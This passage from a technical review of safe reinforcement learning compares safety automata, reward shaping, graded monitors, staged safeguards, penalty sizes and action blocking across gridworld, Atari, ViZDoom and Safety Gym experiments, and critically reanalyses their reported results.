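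The collapse is surprising because potential-based shaping should not change the best policy. The weight λ may partly explain it, since λ multiplies the warnings as well as the violations. With λ = 10, the weight in another of the paper's grid tasks, approaching a violation lowers the reward by 2.25 if it raises the cost by 0.225. Reaching the goal in that task gives a reward of only 1. The agent would regain the lost reward later, but not if it has already learned to avoid the approach. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves attribute the collapse to the delicate balance between penalty and task reward, which small changes in the cost can upset.

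The test shows that the choice of potential can determine whether an agent learns the task at all. It covers only one rule on one grid, so it does not establish that cycle-based potentials are better in general.

### Monitors that measure the margin

Adalat and Belardinelli's quantitative reward monitors also give the agent feedback before it breaks a rule, but by changing the reward itself. Their labels are numbers from 0 to 1 instead of yes or no. In Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is vertical, 0.5 when it leans about 6 degrees, and 0 when it leans about 12 degrees or more.

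The monitor combines these numbers by fixed rules. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the lower of two values, "eventually" keeps the highest value so far, and "always" keeps the lowest. The monitor stores the running values in registers, and its size grows in proportion to the length of the formula. At every step it gives a reward equal to the current value of the formula times a weight. For Cartpole, the weights are 4 for always staying balanced and 2 for reaching the goal position and staying there.

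Under "always balanced", a lean of 6 degrees cuts the value to 0.5 for the rest of the run, even if the pole comes upright again. Because the value never recovers, these rewards do not cancel, and an agent has a reason to keep well clear of the limit. This is often desirable, but it can also favour a riskier policy, as the margin scores in *Temporal Behavior Trees* can. A policy that keeps a margin of 0.9 but fails immediately in one run out of ten averages a reward of 0.81 per step, while one that always keeps a margin of 0.3 averages 0.3.

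Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with each environment's original reward in 12 environments. They scored agents on task completion, averaged over all of training and hidden from the agents. The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments. The table shows some of these results.

| Environment | Original reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor |
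|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The large gains came in physical control tasks, where an angle or a height is a good measure of progress. The last three rows are grid tasks designed to test safety, where the gain was under two percentage points. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that simple distances on a grid ignore obstacles and can draw the agent into the wrong area. The result on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, also contradicts their remark that a graded monitor should always do at least as well as a yes-or-no one.

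### Learning the reward from ranked runs

Potentials and graded monitors both require someone to choose numerical values. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) instead use the automaton only to decide which of two runs is better, and a program learns the reward from those comparisons. The method is based on how developers train language models on human preferences, but an automaton replaces the human judges.

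Each run gets a score equal to a large weight times the number of subgoals completed in the right order, minus a small weight times the distance to the next subgoal. With weights of 10 and 1, a run that completes two subgoals and stops six squares short of the third scores 14. A run that completes one subgoal and stops one square short of the second scores 9, so the first run wins. Only the order matters after that. A neural network or similar model assigns a reward to each move, and training adjusts it until the better run's total exceeds the worse run's by at least a fixed margin m. For each pair, the error is

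max(0, m − (total for the better run − total for the worse run)).

In the static version, the program learns the reward once, from runs by an agent that moves at random. In the dynamic version, the program alternates between improving the agent and ranking the agent's new runs, which gives it examples of late subgoals that a random agent would rarely reach.

Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including collecting materials to forge a sword and moving stock around a warehouse. The dynamic version learned most efficiently on two of the four grid tasks, and both versions were competitive on the other two. On the remaining two tasks, a hilly track and the warehouse, both versions beat every alternative, including a hand-written reward and a reward machine.

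They also tested a variant that scores runs with values learned in a simpler environment. They took 200 partial runs in a dungeon game and had the agent continue each one 50 times from where it ended. The agent succeeded in 94% of the continuations when the partial run had scored above the median, and in 73% of the others.

The comparison with one alternative, potential-based shaping, is doubtful. According to the text, states closer to success have higher potentials, but the printed formula sets the potential equal to the distance from success. At γ = 0.9, moving from two transitions away to one would then give a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. If the program follows the formula, the agent trained this way lost reward whenever it made progress.

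All six tasks are about completing subgoals in order, and rankings are less suited to safety rules. In the stay-or-cross example, where crossing fails one time in ten, a sensible ranking puts a successful crossing first, staying put second and a failed crossing last. Learned totals of 2, 1 and 0 and learned totals of 2, 1 and −100 both fit this ranking with a margin of 1. Crossing has an expected total of 1.8 under the first set, so the agent crosses, but −8.2 under the second, so it stays. Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is close to the best one, but they avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learned totals are close to the true ones for most runs, which rankings alone cannot ensure.

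## Experiments with safeguards that loosen step by step

Omi and colleagues' method, Progressive Safeguarded Learning, changes the rule during training, whereas potentials and margins help an agent learn a fixed rule. The agent starts under blanket bans, and the designer later introduces automata that permit a hazard once the agent has the means to handle it. They compare this to parents exposing a child to bigger risks as it grows.

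For their Minecraft-style grid they wrote the following sequence by hand. A creeper is a hostile monster in the game.

| Safeguard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Two basic safeguards | Never touch lava. Never go near a creeper. |
| Safeguard 1 | Both bans still hold after the agent has picked up wood. |
| Safeguard 2 | Lava is allowed after wood and then the workbench. |
| Safeguard 3 | Creepers are allowed too, after wood, iron and the smith's table. |

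Safeguard 1 adds an automaton state for an agent that carries wood, but it permits nothing new. The agent therefore already has some experience in that state when Safeguard 2 makes the wood useful.

Algorithm 1 in the paper trains the agent on one safeguard:

1. The program loads the values learned under the previous safeguard, or starts afresh if there was none.
2. At each step it pairs the environment state with the automaton state q. If the agent has never been in q before, the program copies over starting values from the automaton state that leads to q.
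3. The agent chooses an action, usually one with a high estimated value, and receives the task reward or the violation penalty.
4. The program stores the move in a memory that belongs to q alone, draws a random batch of moves from that memory and uses them to adjust the values for q.

Training moves to the next safeguard once the expected return from the starting state has settled. As the stay-or-cross example showed, a settled return does not prove that the agent obeys the current rule.

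### What a new automaton state inherits

When the agent keeps its values in a table, the starting value of action a in a new automaton state q is

Q(s, q, a) = (1/k) × Σ Γ^(i−1) × Q(s, q₋ᵢ, a), where i runs from 1 to k.

Here q₋₁ is the automaton state just before q, q₋₂ is the one before that, and k is the number of ancestors the formula uses. The transfer factor Γ (0 < Γ ≤ 1) gives distant ancestors less weight.

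Suppose the agent has just built the bridge and is standing beside the lava. Stepping onto the lava has an estimated value of −10 in "wood", the nearest ancestor, and −4 in "no wood". With Γ = 0.5, the starting value in "bridge" is

½ × (−10 + 0.5 × (−4)) = −6.

The formula is a true average only when Γ is 1. With Γ = 0.5, the weights for two ancestors are 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4, so two ancestors that each have a value of −10 pass on only −7.5, and three pass on about −5.8. The formula therefore weakens both the agent's caution and what it has learned about good actions as the chain of ancestors gets longer.

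Agents with neural networks have a separate network for each automaton state. The program moves a new network's weights a fraction Γ of the way from their initial values to its parent's weights, so at Γ = 1 the new network is a copy of its parent. At Γ = 0.5 the new network need not be half as cautious as its parent, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. In the table version, by contrast, an automaton state with a single ancestor copies that ancestor's values whatever Γ is.

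In "bridge", the agent has to unlearn this caution. On the 10 by 10 grid, stepping from the workbench onto the lava and then to the exit is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but the agent can discover this only by taking the step. Omi and colleagues suggest a common way to explore, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its estimated value. If the other three directions are valued at −1 and the estimate for the lava step starts at −6, the agent takes that step about once in 450 visits to the workbench, compared with almost half of its visits if the estimate starts at 0.

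Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that early penalties can stop an agent from exploring. They trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross an island without entering the water, which brought a penalty and ended the run. The agent learned to assign low values to every state, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, it learned which squares were risky and found the best route. An agent whose safeguards loosen in stages may have the same problem, since it is penalised for touching lava long before any safeguard allows it.

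### The gridworld

In the first experiment, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. A move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so an agent that walks beside lava may slip into it. The labels are also random.

Omi and colleagues compared the full sequence with three alternatives over ten runs. The first was plain reinforcement learning. The second was "intrinsic fear", a 2016 method by Lipton and colleagues that penalises states a few steps away from a violation. The third, which Omi and colleagues call "zero-shot", used only Safeguard 3 from the start. They report the results as curves, without a table of scores.

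| Method | Expected return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | Competitive with plain learning | Fewest |
| Safeguard 3 only | Lower | More than the full sequence |
| Intrinsic fear | Lower | Orders of magnitude more |
| Plain learning | High | Orders of magnitude more |

The agent with only Safeguard 3 did not explore the most rewarding parts of the map. The plot of violations leaves out plain learning and intrinsic fear because their counts were far higher than those of the other two.

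The comparison between the first two rows tests the combined effect of the sequence of safeguards and the inherited values. It does not test whether the automaton is useful, because both agents finish with the same automaton and penalty. Separating the two effects would require another agent that goes through the sequence but learns the values for each new automaton state from scratch. Omi and colleagues also do not say whether the agent with only Safeguard 3 trained for as many steps as the other agent did over all its stages. If it trained for fewer, some of the gap could come from the other agent's extra practice.

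The staged agent explored more, which is a little surprising because inherited caution should make it slower to try the lava. This may be because it had already learned its way around the rest of the map, including where to find the wood and the workbench.

Ten runs are enough to establish a difference of several orders of magnitude, but smaller differences are less certain. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary between training runs in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 5% either side of the average on the easiest tasks and about 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

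### The shooter game

ViZDoom is a research platform built on the game Doom. The agent sees only the image from its own viewpoint, so much of the map is hidden at any moment. The final rule forbids lava until the agent has a shield, and forbids opening the door to an enemy until the agent has both a shield and a weapon. The early safeguards ban lava and the enemy outright. Later safeguards first lift the ban on lava for an agent with a shield, then the ban on the enemy for an agent that also has a weapon.

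Omi and colleagues trained the agent with APPO, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. They used the same three alternatives as on the grid and again did ten runs. The full sequence matched the reward of plain APPO and had the fewest violations of the four methods. The paper again shows these results only as curves.

Plain APPO received only the game's own reward, so it was not penalised for violations. A lower count than plain APPO's could therefore come from the penalty alone rather than the automaton's memory. Omi and colleagues do not say whether the intrinsic-fear agent could observe the automaton state. If it could not, it would have had to infer from the screen which permissions it had earned.

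The task also suits the method unusually well. The agent earns reward for picking up items, including the shield and the weapon that make the hazards permissible, so the game's reward already encourages the safe order. A harder test would put the shield at the far end of the map, so that following the rule reduces the agent's reward, as it does on the bridge grid when the workbench is far away.

In a further ViZDoom test, described in the paper's appendix, a larger violation penalty significantly reduced violations during training while the final reward stayed the same. A simple table of values shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent values all four directions at 0, steps onto lava once, and moves its estimate for that direction halfway to the penalty. With a penalty of −1, the estimate falls to −0.5, and under the exploration rule above the agent has a 17% chance of stepping onto the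 lava again on its next visit. With a penalty of −10, the estimate falls to −5 and the chance is only 0.2%. APPO does not choose actions from such a table, but the effect is probably similar.

The final reward was unchanged, probably because the best policy was already safe at the smaller penalty, so increasing the penalty only helped the agent find it with fewer mistakes. Omi and colleagues connect the unchanged reward to Theorem 15, but that theorem concerns safety rather than reward.

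A larger penalty makes inherited caution harder to unlearn. If a tenfold penalty multiplied both ancestor values in the bridge example by ten, the agent would start at −60 and would almost never try the lava. Omi and colleagues do not report at what size, if any, the penalty began to slow the later stages.

### The language model

The third experiment fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to spot a security weakness in short Python programs that open a network connection. For each program, GPT-2 outputs 1 for safe to deploy or 0 for unsafe. The judge is a second language model whose prompt contains a rule and some examples. It returns 10 if GPT-2's answer agrees with the rule and −10 if it does not. The three safeguards are three versions of this prompt.

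| Prompt | Which programs count as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | All of them |
| 2 | Those that use port 8080 |
| 3 | Those that use port 8080 and a network address other than an empty one or 0.0.0.0 |

An empty address or 0.0.0.0 makes the program accept connections on all of the computer's network interfaces.

The rules get stricter in this experiment, whereas on the grid they get looser. This order is less cautious for a security check, because GPT-2 can get the maximum reward under the first prompt by calling every program safe, and must then unlearn this under the second.

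According to Omi and colleagues, GPT-2 made progress when given the three prompts in order but failed to reach a meaningful reward with the third prompt alone. They plot the average reward but do not give the number of runs. An average reward of r means that a share of (r + 10)/20 of the answers were correct, so an average of 6 would mean 80%. The two curves are comparable only once both models face the third prompt, because the first prompt is so easy to satisfy.

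Even then, the average depends on the mix of programs. If 70% of them were unsafe, a model that always answered 0 would average a reward of 4 without reading any code. Omi and colleagues do not report the mix or any results on programs held out of training. Nor do they report how often the judge was right, although a few lines of ordinary code could have checked the port and the address exactly.

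This experiment is not a useful test of a safety automaton. Each run consists of one question and one answer, and nothing earlier affects whether the answer is correct, so there is no history to track. The reward also penalises a false alarm as much as a missed weakness, so it measures accuracy rather than safety. The experiment does suggest that a small model can learn a rule more easily when the conditions arrive one at a time.

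### Later tests of staged training

No one seems to have published a replication of the three experiments, but other researchers have since tested staged training and reported it more fully. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six safety tasks in ViZDoom, each with three levels of difficulty. They trained one agent on the three levels in turn, for 100 million steps each, and another on the hardest level for all 300 million. Both used an algorithm that keeps adjusting the weight on violations to hold them near a limit. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at distant enemies and must not hit bystanders.

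| Task | Training | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Hardest level only | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Three levels in turn | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Hardest level only | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Three levels in turn | 15.32 | 5.22 |

The total number of steps was equal, so extra practice cannot explain these gains. However, the researchers chose the two tasks because the agent's performance differed so much between levels, which made them likely to show a benefit. HASARD's levels also become harder from stage to stage, whereas in Progressive Safeguarded Learning, Omi and colleagues keep the same map and loosen the rule.

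The results in *CRAX* are more mixed. Training on three levels in turn gave no benefit in a task where the agent moves between goals and avoids hazards. It helped a simulated walker avoid hazards on its path and a humanoid move under a low ceiling. With a robot arm, it helped every algorithm except the one used in HASARD's staged training.

CRAX also reports a test of the opposite order, in which the agent first learned the task with no safety limit and then trained with one. With the robot arm, all but one of the algorithms still exceeded the limit at the end, which supports starting with restrictions. For the walker, starting without a limit helped, because agents trained with the limit from the beginning had become too cautious. The best order therefore seems to depend on whether the agent is more likely to end up exceeding the limit or being too cautious.

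A designer might also relax the restrictions according to the agent's own record. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) does this for a car that is learning to change lanes. A teacher policy intervenes when the immediate safety cost is too high, and the threshold for intervening depends on how safely the student has driven recently, so the student gains independence as it improves. Omi and colleagues instead judge readiness by the return, which combines safety with task success.

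Another approach is to give the agent the complete rule at the start. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) does this and uses the automaton to determine what is forbidden in each state. For the bridge rule, lava would be forbidden in "no wood" and "wood" but allowed in "bridge". A network learns to predict whether an action will lead to a violation, and the agent picks the most rewarding action among those predicted to be safe. The network receives the automaton state as an input, so the agent does not start in "bridge" with an avoidance of lava copied from an earlier state. Manganaris and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several simulated control tasks, and they ran the method on a real robot arm in a cluttered cabinet. They describe penalties for unsafe transitions as brittle in complex environments.

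In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026), the agent learns to summarise its progress on a rule instead of relying on a hand-built automaton. It outperformed automaton-based methods on grid and robot tasks. It can also learn some rules that no finite automaton can track, such as one that requires a number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

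Progressive Safeguarded Learning reduces violations during training but does not rule them out. Recent work on meta-reinforcement learning, which uses experience from many tasks to learn new ones quickly, has a stricter aim. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* presents a way to adapt a policy to a new task while satisfying the safety constraints at every step of the adaptation. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour also require that the agent never violate a constraint while learning the new task.

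## Experiments on the added state and on penalty size

The safeguard experiments changed several things at once, so they do not show how much an agent gains from seeing the automaton's state, or how its behaviour depends on the size of the penalty. Quint and colleagues had tested both effects on simulated robots and Atari games in a 2019 paper, which they revised in 2020.

### Showing the agent the automaton state

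In Safety Gym, a robot drives around a flat arena scattered with hazards. Quint and colleagues used two robots, Point and Car, and three tasks: reaching a goal area, pressing buttons and pushing a box. With two levels of difficulty, this makes 12 environments.

The experiments compared two agents in each environment. Both learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and had a limit of 25 violations per run. The program enforced this limit by adjusting the weight on violations. The only difference was that one agent also received the automaton state as an input.

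The table gives the results as percentages of what PPO achieved without any safety constraint. In each cell, the first number is for the agent without the automaton state and the second for the agent with it. The return and the final violations are averages over the last 25 runs.

| Environment | Return | Final violations | Violations over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 91.8 → 75.0 | 92.5 → 42.7 | 50.3 → 28.1 |
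| Point-Goal2 | 2.1 → 19.5 | 6.2 → 8.3 | 15.5 → 7.8 |
| Point-Button1 | 34.3 → 25.2 | 29.6 → 12.9 | 21.8 → 12.8 |
| Point-Button2 | 16.6 → 25.1 | 25.5 → 13.0 | 11.8 → 14.1 |
| Point-Push1 | 69.2 → 54.9 | 49.6 → 4.2 | 54.3 → 6.1 |
| Point-Push2 | 67.0 → 93.8 | 29.5 → 17.3 | 25.8 → 14.8 |
| Car-Goal1 | 80.3 → 82.5 | 47.5 → 29.5 | 44.5 → 28.4 |
| Car-Goal2 | 2.1 → 0.5 | 4.6 → 1.1 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Car-Button1 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 8.3 | 11.8 → 7.1 |
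| Car-Button2 | 0.9 → 3.1 | 0.9 → 14.7 | 7.8 → 7.6 |
| Car-Push1 | 88.2 → 73.7 | 38.7 → 3.2 | 42.0 → 6.9 |
| Car-Push2 | 2.5 → 25.6 | 11.5 → 8.6 | 20.2 → 12.4 |

With the automaton state, violations over training fell in 11 of the 12 environments, typically by about 40%. Final violations fell in nine, and the return rose in seven. If the state made no difference, 11 or more improvements would occur by chance about once in 300 tries, nine or more about once in 14, and seven or more nearly two times in five. The evidence is therefore strong only for violations over training, and these odds are only a rough guide because the environments share robots and tasks.

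Quint and colleagues write that the agent with the automaton state "dominates" the other in six environments, meaning it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on one of them. They count violations over training. Counting final violations instead reduces the number to four, because the agent with the automaton state ended with more violations in Point-Goal2 and both Car-Button environments, while Point-Button2 is added. In Car-Goal2 and the two Car-Button environments, neither agent earned more than about 3% of the unconstrained return, so both had barely learned the task.

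Final violations also fell in the five environments where the return fell. Both agents had the same limit, so some of the agents with the automaton state may have reduced violations further than the limit required.

The automaton state probably helps in Safety Gym because it gives the robot the most important information, how close the nearest hazard is, in a convenient form. Mani and colleagues got a similar benefit on their island by giving the agent its distance to the water. The gain in Safety Gym cannot come from memory, because the automaton state records only how close the hazard is now, and the robot already receives the sensor readings.

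This convenient form has a small drawback, which is that the network has to learn how to compress the automaton state into the few numbers it uses. Quint and colleagues noticed that agents with the extra input generally did worse in the earliest part of training, until this compression stabilised.

They also tried fixed penalties in place of the adjustable weight. In the environments they highlight, the agent with the automaton state did better at every penalty size. Larger penalties lowered both violations and return.

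### Small penalties in Atari games

Some of the Atari rules do depend on the past. Besides the rule against left-right-left-right dithering, an "over-actuation" rule forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, another rule forbids leaving the paddle more than 10 pixels to one side of the ball for three steps without moving towards it. In Space Invaders, a "danger zone" rule requires the player to dodge when an enemy bullet comes within 12 pixels.

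Quint and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 10 million steps with a fixed penalty for each violation, then tested them for 100,000 steps. For each rule, the table shows the penalty that led to the fewest violations. The first number in each pair is for an ordinary agent.

| Game and rule | Penalty | Violations per 100 steps | Score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 0.001 | 13.59 → 0.45 | 272 → 297 |
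| Breakout, dithering | 0.001 | 0.12 → 0.0008 | 272 → 264 |
| Breakout, paddle near ball | 0.0025 | 13.40 → 6.15 | 272 → 315 |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 0.01 | 9.74 → 2.71 | 2,250 → 1,859 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 0.01 | 1.61 → 0.08 | 2,250 → 1,609 |
| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 0.01 | 10.88 → 5.39 | 605 → 599 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 0.005 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 605 → 629 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 | 605 → 595 |

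The ordinary agent had neither the penalty nor the automaton state, so the table shows their combined effect but not whether the memory in these automata helped.

In Breakout, a penalty of only 0.001 reduced over-actuation by a factor of 30. Standard Atari training counts each scoring event as 1 point, so this penalty is a thousandth of the reward for hitting a brick. Such a small penalty probably works because most of these violations gained the agent nothing. While the ball is far away, the paddle's direction hardly matters, so a tiny penalty is enough to change which action the agent chooses.

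The rise in score from 272 to 297 is less certain than the fall in violations. The ordinary agent's scores had a standard deviation of 43, and the researchers picked the best of several settings using the same test results they report. The gain to 315 under the paddle rule is easier to explain, because staying near the ball helps in Breakout.

In Seaquest, reducing dithering took a larger penalty and lowered the score more. With a penalty of 0.001, the agent dithered almost as often as the ordinary agent (1.58 times per 100 steps, compared with 1.61). At 0.01 the dithering nearly stopped, but the score fell to 1,609. Quint and colleagues suggest that penalised agents scored less because their games were shorter, on the grounds that the reward per step did not fall. That fits the results for Breakout and Space Invaders. In Seaquest, however, the reward per step fell by about a fifth under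 both rules, though the results varied a lot between runs.

The best penalty also depended on how the agent replayed its experience. In earlier experiments, Quint and colleagues had used prioritised replay, which trains the agent more often on moves whose outcomes differed most from its predictions. This made the best penalties much smaller. A penalty that works with one learning algorithm may therefore be far too large for another, even in the same game.

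### Larger penalties for simulated robots

The next table shows a wider range of penalties in two robot tasks. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner, and the rule forbids dithering in any of its six joints. Reacher is an arm that must touch a target, and the rule limits the total force over any three steps. Rewards in Reacher are negative, so rewards closer to zero are better. Violations are counted per run.

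| Penalty | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah violations | Reacher reward | Reacher violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1,555 | 82.8 | −6.55 | 0.61 |
| 0, with automaton state | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.28 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.55 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.28 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.36 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 | −13.44 | 0.00 |

The first two rows hardly differ, as expected, because an agent that receives no penalty has no use for the automaton state. For the half-cheetah, the reward was highest at a penalty of 10, presumably because a robot that jerks its joints back and forth less also runs better. The largest penalty gave the fewest violations and the lowest reward, but the robot still dithered about 17 times per run.

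The Reacher results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Violations had already stopped at a penalty of 10. If a policy without violations has the highest return at that penalty, it should also have the highest return at 100 or 1,000, because a larger penalty lowers the return only for policies that break the rule. Yet the reward was about two and a half times as negative at 1,000 as at 10.

A second Reacher rule, whose limit on force varies with the distance to the target, offers a clue. The agents' violations rounded to zero at every penalty, including 0, but the reward fell from −5.93 at a penalty of 0 to −11.40 at a penalty of 1,000. Violations can hardly explain this drop. The agents also trained on the learned graded cost, and at a weight of 1,000 its warnings may have outweighed the task reward.

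Later work also found that the right penalty size varies from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, a 2025 paper, penalises an agent for proposing unsafe actions, which a safety layer then corrects. Every penalty weight tested reduced the corrections in a pendulum task and an energy-management task, but only the higher weights did so for a quadrotor drone. A low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so that the best actions for the task were usually unsafe.

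Penalties can also interfere with early exploration. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that received penalties of 1 and 1,000. The penalised drone agent was given a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration at the start.

A larger penalty does not necessarily make an agent keep its distance. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), researchers trained agents to steer past pillars of one radius, then tested them with pillars of other sizes. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 left the clearance at about 10 millimetres, indistinguishable from that at the default penalty. Only one of the ten agents trained at the higher penalty still succeeded more than half the time with pillars 5.5 centimetres in radius. Penalties of 10 did not reproduce the margin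 that the researchers got from a graded reward for keeping away from the pillars.

This is natural for a penalty that applies only on contact. If the agent can reliably pass the pillar at a distance of 10 millimetres, it is never penalised, so a penalty of any size gives it no incentive to move further away. A safety automaton whose only label is "collision" would have the same limitation.

### A penalty the agent sets for itself

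The best penalty depends on the task, so it would help if the agent could find it during training. In a 2023 version of their paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their Minmax penalty, which is the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far.

The experiments began with a four-state example that could be solved exactly. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move, and the safe exit is two moves away while the unsafe one is only one. If taking the unsafe exit also deducts only 1 point, the best policy is to take it. If it deducts more than 2, the best policy is to head for the safe exit.

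The next test used a small grid with a goal, a wall and one lava square, which ended the run. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. The agent used tabular Q-learning and explored by acting at random one time in ten.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent with fixed lava rewards between −5 and 0, for 10,000 episodes each, and averaged the results over 70 runs. With small penalties, the agent learned policies that often ended in the lava. Large penalties prevented this but slowed learning. The penalty that the agent set for itself balanced safety and learning speed well. The paper plots these results on a normalised scale, so readers can't tell how much each penalty slowed learning or improved safety.

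A rough calculation shows why a small penalty fails. A random action pushes the agent in any one direction with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16. Suppose the short route passes the lava on one square, a detour takes two extra steps, and an agent that gets past the lava can expect to earn another 0.7 points. The detour costs 0.2 points. It is worthwhile only if the penalty P makes the expected loss from the lava larger than that:

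(0.7 + P)/16 > 0.2, so P > 2.5.

The researchers then varied the slip probability from 0 to 0.5. The agent's own penalty grew as the grid became more random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues add in a later poster that the agent took either a short or a long safe route, depending on how random the grid was. The failure rate also rose, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava.

They conclude that more randomness calls for a larger penalty. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it measures the penalty the agent learned, not the smallest one that would have worked. Accidental falls lower the agent's value estimates and so raise the learned penalty, whether or not a larger one is necessary. In the rough calculation above, which ignores delays caused by slipping, a slip probability of 0.5 doubles the risk beside the lava and reduces the necessary penalty from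 2.5 to 0.9. Their worst-case formula can instead give a larger penalty as randomness increases, because it allows for every possible task reward.

### The Minmax penalty in Safety Gym

The main experiment used a harder version of Point-Goal1, in which touching a hazard ends the run with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared four agents, all based on TRPO, an older relative of PPO, or on a closely related algorithm:

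| Agent | How it treats collisions |
|---|---|
| TRPO | Receives the environment's −1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a weight on collisions to meet a cost limit |
| CPO | Chooses each policy update to keep the predicted cost within a limit |
| TRPO-Minmax | Replaces the −1 with the penalty it has learned |

The cost limit was zero, which worked best of the limits tried. Each run lasted at most 1,000 steps. According to the paper, the results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds, but the code page of Nangue Tasse and colleagues lists only three seeds for the experiments.

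The first three agents earned high returns but kept colliding with hazards, so their runs were short. TRPO-Minmax had a much lower failure rate. Its return was also lower, partly because the environment rewards the agent for moving towards the goal, and a detour around a hazard earns less of this reward. Its paths show that it still reached the goals.

The result is good evidence that −1 was too small a penalty for this task, but weaker evidence that penalties work better than cost limits. A run ends at the first collision, so its total cost is at most 1, whereas a run in the original Safety Gym can contain dozens of violations. TRPO-Lagrangian raises its weight in proportion to how far the average cost exceeds the limit, so in this version the weight may have risen too slowly to matter. The main comparison also lacks an agent with a larger fixed penalty, such as −10 or −50, so it is hard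 to tell whether learning the penalty helped or any large fixed penalty would have worked as well.

Random actions made little difference to the failure rate or return of TRPO-Minmax in a simpler environment with one large pillar between the robot and its goal. The results are averages over five runs.

The 2026 conference version of the work, by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, again reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks, but its abstract gives no figures. The earlier poster is more explicit about the trade-off, reporting that the agents solve their tasks when doing so does not compromise safety.

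In all these experiments, a violation ends the run. A safeguard automaton usually lets the run continue and repeats the penalty, so a designer would need to adjust a penalty learned in this way before using it there. Nangue Tasse and colleagues list unsafe states that do not end the run as a limitation of their method. They also note that it treats every violation as equally serious, and suggest scaling the penalty down for minor ones.

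### Replacing forbidden actions in Atari

Quint and colleagues also tested action blocking, which does not need a penalty. Before each move, the program checks whether the agent's preferred action would put the automaton in a violating state. If it would, the program tries the agent's second choice, then the third, until it finds an action that obeys the rule. This works for the Atari rules because at least one action is always allowed and the program can predict the automaton's next state without knowing how the game will respond.

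They applied blocking during training, the final test, or both. The table gives the score per game, with settings chosen to maximise it. There were no violations when blocking was active in the test, so the table lists violations only for agents trained with blocking but tested without it.

| Game and rule | Blocking throughout | Training only | Violations per 100 steps, training only | Test only |
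|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, over-actuation | 302 | 320 | 0.09 | 315 |
| Breakout, dithering | 295 | 277 | 0.007 | 275 |
| Breakout, paddle near ball | 218 | 282 | 0.11 | 229 |
| Seaquest, over-actuation | 1,927 | 1,900 | 8.30 | 1,896 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,285 | 2,256 | 0.01 | 2,268 |
| Space Invaders, over-actuation | 587 | 583 | 14.62 | 583 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 614 | 734 | 0.0 | 614 |
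| Space Invaders, dithering | 627 | 624 | 0.008 | 627 |

For most rules, blocking lowered the score little or not at all from the ordinary agent's 272, 2,250 and 605. The clearest exception was the paddle rule, for which blocking lowered the score to 218. Quint and colleagues say that their limit of 10 pixels was too strict. When the same rule was enforced with a penalty instead, the score rose to 315, because the agent could break the rule when there was a good reason to.

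Agents trained with blocking did not always avoid over-actuating once blocking was turned off. The Breakout agent rarely over-actuated, but the Seaquest agent did so 8.30 times per 100 steps, close to the ordinary agent's 9.74, and the Space Invaders agent did so 14.62 times, more than the ordinary agent's 10.88. An agent whose forbidden moves are always replaced may never learn that they are bad, so a designer who relies on blocking should expect to keep it on.

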